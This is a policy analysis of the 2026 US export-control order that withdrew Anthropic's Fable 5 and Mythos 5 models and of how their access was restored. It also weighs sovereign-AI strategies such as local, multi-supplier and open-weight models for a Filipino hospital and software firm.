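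Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the finding was narrow and revealed no capability that other public models lacked. No company can yet make safeguards that nobody can bypass, so recalling models on such grounds would, in Anthropic's view, "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

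Officials had some reason to be alarmed, since Anthropic had spent two months explaining how dangerous this class of model could be. *No longer a fable, not a myth either*, an opinion piece from Türkiye's public broadcaster TRT World, argues that AI companies gained influence over regulation by insisting that frontier AI is no ordinary product, but that this also "made them more governable". Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, however, since an American criminal could have got past the safeguards as easily as a foreign one. Export controls govern what foreigners can obtain, and the government may have restricted access by nationality simply because it could use that power quickly.

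The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the June order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. According to TRT World, the order was new because it controlled the use of a model through Anthropic's servers. The United States had already restricted the advanced chips that countries need to train models, and officials also worried about model weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker. Use through Anthropic's servers had attracted much less scrutiny because customers never have the weights and can lose access at any time.

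The order also affected companies inside the United States. Under export law, letting a foreign employee use controlled technology can count as exporting it, even if the employee works in the country. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company's sales or coding software might pass such an employee's requests to Fable 5 without the employee opening Claude.

Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, could still use the older Mythos Preview. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was cut off.

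### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and institutions. Hürriyet Daily News' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic's work on the risks had made "significant progress".

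The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained an additional classifier, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Until then, the administration's arrangements for testing new models had been voluntary.

When it announced the return, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

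- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before release.
- It will investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly and tell the government about them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for frontier AI companies.

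Earlier testing may make another sudden recall less likely, but none of these commitments gives foreign customers warning of a future order or a right to challenge it. US officials could also object to a model before its release, and foreign customers might never know what they had missed.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is. The proposed scale measures how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of misuse it allows, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could learn the method. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale might have prevented the June shutdown if officials had accepted the score, but the proposal would not require them to.

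Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the controls but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He complained, in remarks quoted by CyberScoop, that the bureau that stopped Fable was letting companies sell high-end AI chips to China in exchange for a cut of the proceeds. The White House had issued an executive order on testing frontier models on 2 June, ten days before the ban. Anthropic had worked with officials on that approach for weeks, and the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The ban still took Anthropic by surprise, so its customers abroad had little chance of anticipating such an order.

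### Mythos outside the United States

Customers abroad got Fable 5 back after 19 days, but direct access to Mythos returned more slowly:

| Date | Fable outside the US | Mythos outside the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Not yet released | Anthropic extends Mythos Preview to organisations in about 15 countries |
| 12 June | Offline, as in the US | Mythos 5 offline |
| 1 July | Fable 5 restored | Mythos 5 restored only to a set of US organisations |
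| 21 August | Fable 5 available | Claude Enterprise customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 available | Mythos 5.1 limited to a set of US organisations |
| November | Fable 5.2 available | Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 |

When Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to include more international partners. tbreak (2026), a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, noted that customers there could buy Fable 5.1 but that Anthropic had not confirmed any access to Mythos 5.1. So 81 days after the June order, the newest Mythos model was still available only to Americans.

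That rule may no longer apply. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current product page, says vetted organisations can get the model through the two verification programmes. It mentions no restriction by country, but it doesn't promise that applicants abroad will be accepted. Anthropic said in August that it was expanding Project Glasswing in collaboration with the US government, so officials probably still influence who gets access through it.

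Some foreign organisations may benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. Anthropic is working with security firms to build the model into products that hospitals and utilities already use, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A hospital might receive a list of suggested fixes for its software, much as Claude Security's customers do. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access.

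### The Inquirer commentary

The Philippine commentary *Why Claude Fable should have us thinking about AI Sovereignty* (Inquirer, 19 June 2026) responds more to the model's withdrawal than to its release. The author mainly wonders about the release how a supposedly dangerous model could become available to ordinary users so quickly. The author writes "Back to Opus for us" and thinks ordinary users lost little when the model disappeared, because they hadn't had time to rely on it.

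The commentary expresses more concern about companies and public services that depend on AI. It describes how US policy swung from Vice President JD Vance's attack on AI regulation in early 2025 to a request that companies submit models for review, and then to the ban. The author argues that if the US government can block one model without much explanation, it could do the same to other AI systems or any other software. The commentary also quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who predicted that the uncertainty would push other countries towards "sovereign AI" and even Chinese AI.

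The author wants the Philippine government to deploy small models made for specific uses, which might also inspire start-ups. The author doesn't want the country to compete at building frontier models or, given its tensions with China, to switch to Chinese AI. Developers should also consult the communities that will use the models and avoid the environmental damage that the author associates with America's enormous data centres.

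Another reason for local models, according to the commentary, is that Filipinos didn't build today's AI and it doesn't reflect their culture. This argument is separate from the one about being cut off and can lead to different choices. A model that explains a prescription well in Cebuano would be useful even if the United States never blocked anything again. A backup for a programmer's agent needs to be very good at programming, which small models may not be, but it doesn't need to know anything about the Philippines.

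The Inquirer gives no budget, but a similar project in Singapore began with about $52 million of government money, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a Brookings report published four months before the ban. The project, SEA-LION, makes models for Southeast Asian languages. Like the models the Inquirer wants, they aren't meant to compete with frontier models. Tanner and colleagues also think most countries have more room to act independently in applications than in chips or frontier models, which supports the Inquirer's choice.

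### What a Filipino hospital or software firm lost

If a hospital and a software firm in Manila had started using Fable 5 when it became available there on 10 June, they would have had two working days with it before the ban came early on Saturday morning, Manila time. 12 June was a public holiday, Philippine Independence Day.

The withdrawal would have made little difference to the hospital's clinical questions, because Fable 5's classifiers were already sending most of them to Opus 4.8. The hospital did lose Fable 5 for tasks such as billing, scheduling and software maintenance, but staff had managed with older models the week before.

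The software firm had more to lose because Fable 5 was especially good at long programming jobs. If the model was half a year ahead of Opus 4.8, Merali's estimate from office tasks suggests that losing it reduced each programmer's output by about 4%, or half a day's work over 13 working days. With the 28% advantage invented for the model of the delay, the loss would have been nearly three days. The firm also paid half as much per token for Opus 4.8 as for Fable 5. If it had built Fable 5 into a product, it had to redirect the product's requests to another model, which could have given its staff a difficult weekend.

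The firm didn't fall behind its American competitors, but only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality and withdrew Fable 5 from Americans too. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. If AI companies develop reliable checks, the next order could leave a firm in Chicago with the best model and its rival in Manila without it. The American firm could then win contracts for as long as the ban lasted. This would be much closer to the underclass that people feared in launch week, though access would depend more on nationality than on paying for a subscription.

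### Building models at home

The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, said the withdrawal marked the arrival of the "kill switch". In *Dependence Day?* (2026), it points out that users had lost access to other software before. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services under US sanctions.

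The Council wants Europe to build its own frontier research capacity, using part of the computing power of publicly funded centres such as Alice Recoque in France and Jupiter in Germany. It also wants public bodies to favour European suppliers and wants European laboratories to recruit foreign researchers affected by the restrictions in the United States. Putting American AI in French data centres would not be enough, because the American company could still switch it off.

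TRT World similarly describes national models as "strategic insurance". Its examples include Türkiye's Bilge family of Turkish-language models and the UAE's Falcon models. But it concedes that computing power is the hard limit. A country can announce a national model without having the chips, electricity and engineers to train and run a good one.

None of this would have helped a Filipino hospital or software firm in June unless the Philippines had started years earlier. Even then, a domestic model would have been worth using during those 19 days only if it was better than Opus 4.8. Few countries could expect to build one that good, and a national model that falls behind costs money whether or not anyone uses it. Tanner and colleagues call this the risk of stranded investment.

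Richer countries were already finding it hard to reduce their dependence. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Britain gave a new Sovereign AI Unit £500 million in April and promised another £1.1 billion for AI hardware in June. It also reports that the EU announced measures to strengthen its technology industry. The French council complained that Europe was doing more to increase supply than demand. The advertising executive Maurice Lévy called for a €100 billion European fund, roughly 2,000 times what Singapore initially put into SEA-LION.

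The British government was spending 90% of its cloud budget with large American companies, according to Mark Boost, whose British company Civo competes with them. The French defence company Thales was working with Google on a "sovereign cloud" for Germany. Such a cloud may protect data from some kinds of foreign access, but it wouldn't necessarily keep an American AI model running if the US government ordered its maker to withdraw it.

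### Running a model under local control

A country can also run a model that someone else built. Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, proposes three tests of whether the customer controls such a system. The customer must be able to adapt the model and decide when to update it. The data must stay inside the country, on infrastructure that no outside company can access. The customer must also be able to move the system elsewhere and keep it running if the supplier's services stop.

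Aidan Gomez's tests are useful, and Claude wholly or partly fails each one because Anthropic runs it remotely and decides when to release or withdraw a version. But the tests also favour what Gomez sells, since he is the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian company whose models customers can run themselves. He says little about how much less capable a model customers might have to accept to get this control.

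A Filipino hospital with such a system would have had no disruption on 12 June. It might already have valued keeping patient records on its own machines. But it would have had to pay for hardware and maintenance, and Opus 4.8 would probably have answered its harder questions better. The software firm would have had even less reason to switch, unless its clients insisted that their code never leave the building. For both, the advantage over Opus 4.8 was protection in case that model was shut down, but it remained available.

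The Inquirer's small models would need to pass the same tests. If the Philippines trained a model for local clinics but ran it on an American company's servers, another order could still interrupt it. The clinics could protect themselves by running a copy on a computer in the building, which is easier with a small model than with anything close to Fable 5.

### Relying on several suppliers

Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat and co-founder of the AI company Sakana AI, thinks it is a mistake for countries to try to own a leading model. In *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US* (Ito, 2026), published in the magazine The Asset, he argues that a national model could cost tens of billions of dollars and fall behind within months. He thinks countries should instead secure access to many models, learn to judge them independently, and make it easy to switch. Blocking one model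 would then achieve less, so other governments would have less reason to try.

This would have worked well in June. A software firm that had already tested Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its own work could have moved to either that weekend. It would have needed to keep its instructions and tools compatible with both and repeat its tests whenever a model changed. This work takes time but costs far less than training a model. A hospital would have to be more careful, because a new model might make different mistakes with medication or patient records.

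Ito also wants America's allies to secure continued access to frontier AI, starting with Japan and the other G7 countries. A guarantee would have been better for the Manila firm than a backup, since the firm could have kept Fable 5. But Britain and the EU sought exemptions from the June order, and reports suggested that the US government would refuse the British request. The EU discussed a "trusted partner" arrangement with US officials, who had made no commitment by 22 June. The Philippines, an American treaty ally outside the G7, had little reason to expect better treatment. Even a signed guarantee might have an exception for national security, the reason the government gave for the ban.

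Tanner and colleagues recommend a broader version of this approach, which they call "managed interdependence". They argue that almost no country can control everything AI needs, from minerals and electricity to chips, data and models. Even the United States depends on Taiwan for advanced chips. For each dependency, governments should therefore ask whether losing it would stop everything else, whether they could improve their position within three to five years, whether there are real alternatives, and how to reduce the risk if there are none.

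An unreliable internet connection might be a bigger danger to the Manila hospital than losing Fable 5. The software firm might be able to replace its AI model in a day but not the American cloud service that stored its code. Managed interdependence would direct money to those problems first. In June, it would have left both organisations in roughly the same position as Ito's approach, with a tested alternative and contracts that made switching easy, but no way to keep Fable 5. Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that contracts offer limited protection under geopolitical stress.

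Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and a policy of interdependence helps their sales abroad. The report says the donations didn't influence its findings. Its main argument doesn't depend on trusting American companies, since it recommends reducing reliance on any one supplier.

### Open-weight models

Nobody can remotely withdraw an open-weight model once a customer has downloaded it. This makes open-weight models the cheapest way to meet most of Gomez's tests, and a Filipino developer can adapt one to local languages without paying to train one from scratch. In June, though, open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on average. The hospital and the software firm would probably have got better results from Opus 4.8, so an open model would again have been useful mainly as a backup.

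Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Tanner and colleagues cite 818 million downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, compared with 601 million for American models and 141 million for European ones. Downloads don't measure use, since one company may download the same files many times. But a Philippine organisation that wants the best open model may well have to choose a Chinese one.

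The Inquirer's objection to Chinese AI is strongest when a Chinese company runs the model and receives the hospital's data. Running the downloaded model on a computer in Manila avoids that problem but doesn't remove whatever the developer trained into it. Tanner and colleagues point out that China's content controls affect Chinese models. This influence could matter in a school's history lessons, but much less in software that sorts invoices. A hospital would still need to test the model's medical answers, as it would with an American one.

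Chinese developers could also stop publishing their best models, or their government could stop them. China drafted its own export controls on AI technologies in October 2026. Such rules may affect future releases, but they can't delete a model that a hospital has already downloaded. The hospital could keep using that model indefinitely, though without a replacement the model would fall further behind newer ones each year.

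### If the next ban is wider

Between 12 June and 1 July, an account with Anthropic and a plan for going back to Opus 4.8 were enough for most purposes. The case for spending more therefore depends on the chance of a worse ban. Suppose the United States cut the Philippines off from every American AI model for a year, including those on American cloud services:

| Preparation | What would keep working | What could still go wrong |
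|---|---|---|
| A national frontier model | Nearly everything, if the model is good enough | The country can't import new chips |
| Small models for specific uses | The hospital or government tasks they were built for | They can't replace a programming agent |
| A commercial model on local servers | Whatever it did before the ban | The supplier stops providing updates |
| Accounts with several AI companies | Only the non-American models | Other governments impose bans too |
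| Managed interdependence | Systems with a tested non-American replacement | Planners overlooked an American component |
| Open-weight models on local computers | Most ordinary office work and much programming | The computers are too few or too slow |

A software firm could estimate whether an open-weight backup is worth keeping. Suppose the backup costs 1% of the firm's yearly output, and that without it, a ban on all American models would cut output by a quarter for three months. The ban would cost about 6% of a year's output (0.25 × 0.25). If the backup prevented the whole loss, it would pay for itself if such bans happened more often than about once every six years. If it prevented only half the loss, they would have to happen more often than about once every three years. A repeat of June, at half a day per programmer, would cost only about 0.2% of a year's output, which wouldn't justify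 the backup even if it happened every year.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows how likely a wider ban is. But the hospital should probably prepare for one even if it's unlikely, at least for any AI system that affects treatment. A patient may not be able to wait until July, as a programmer with a delayed project can.
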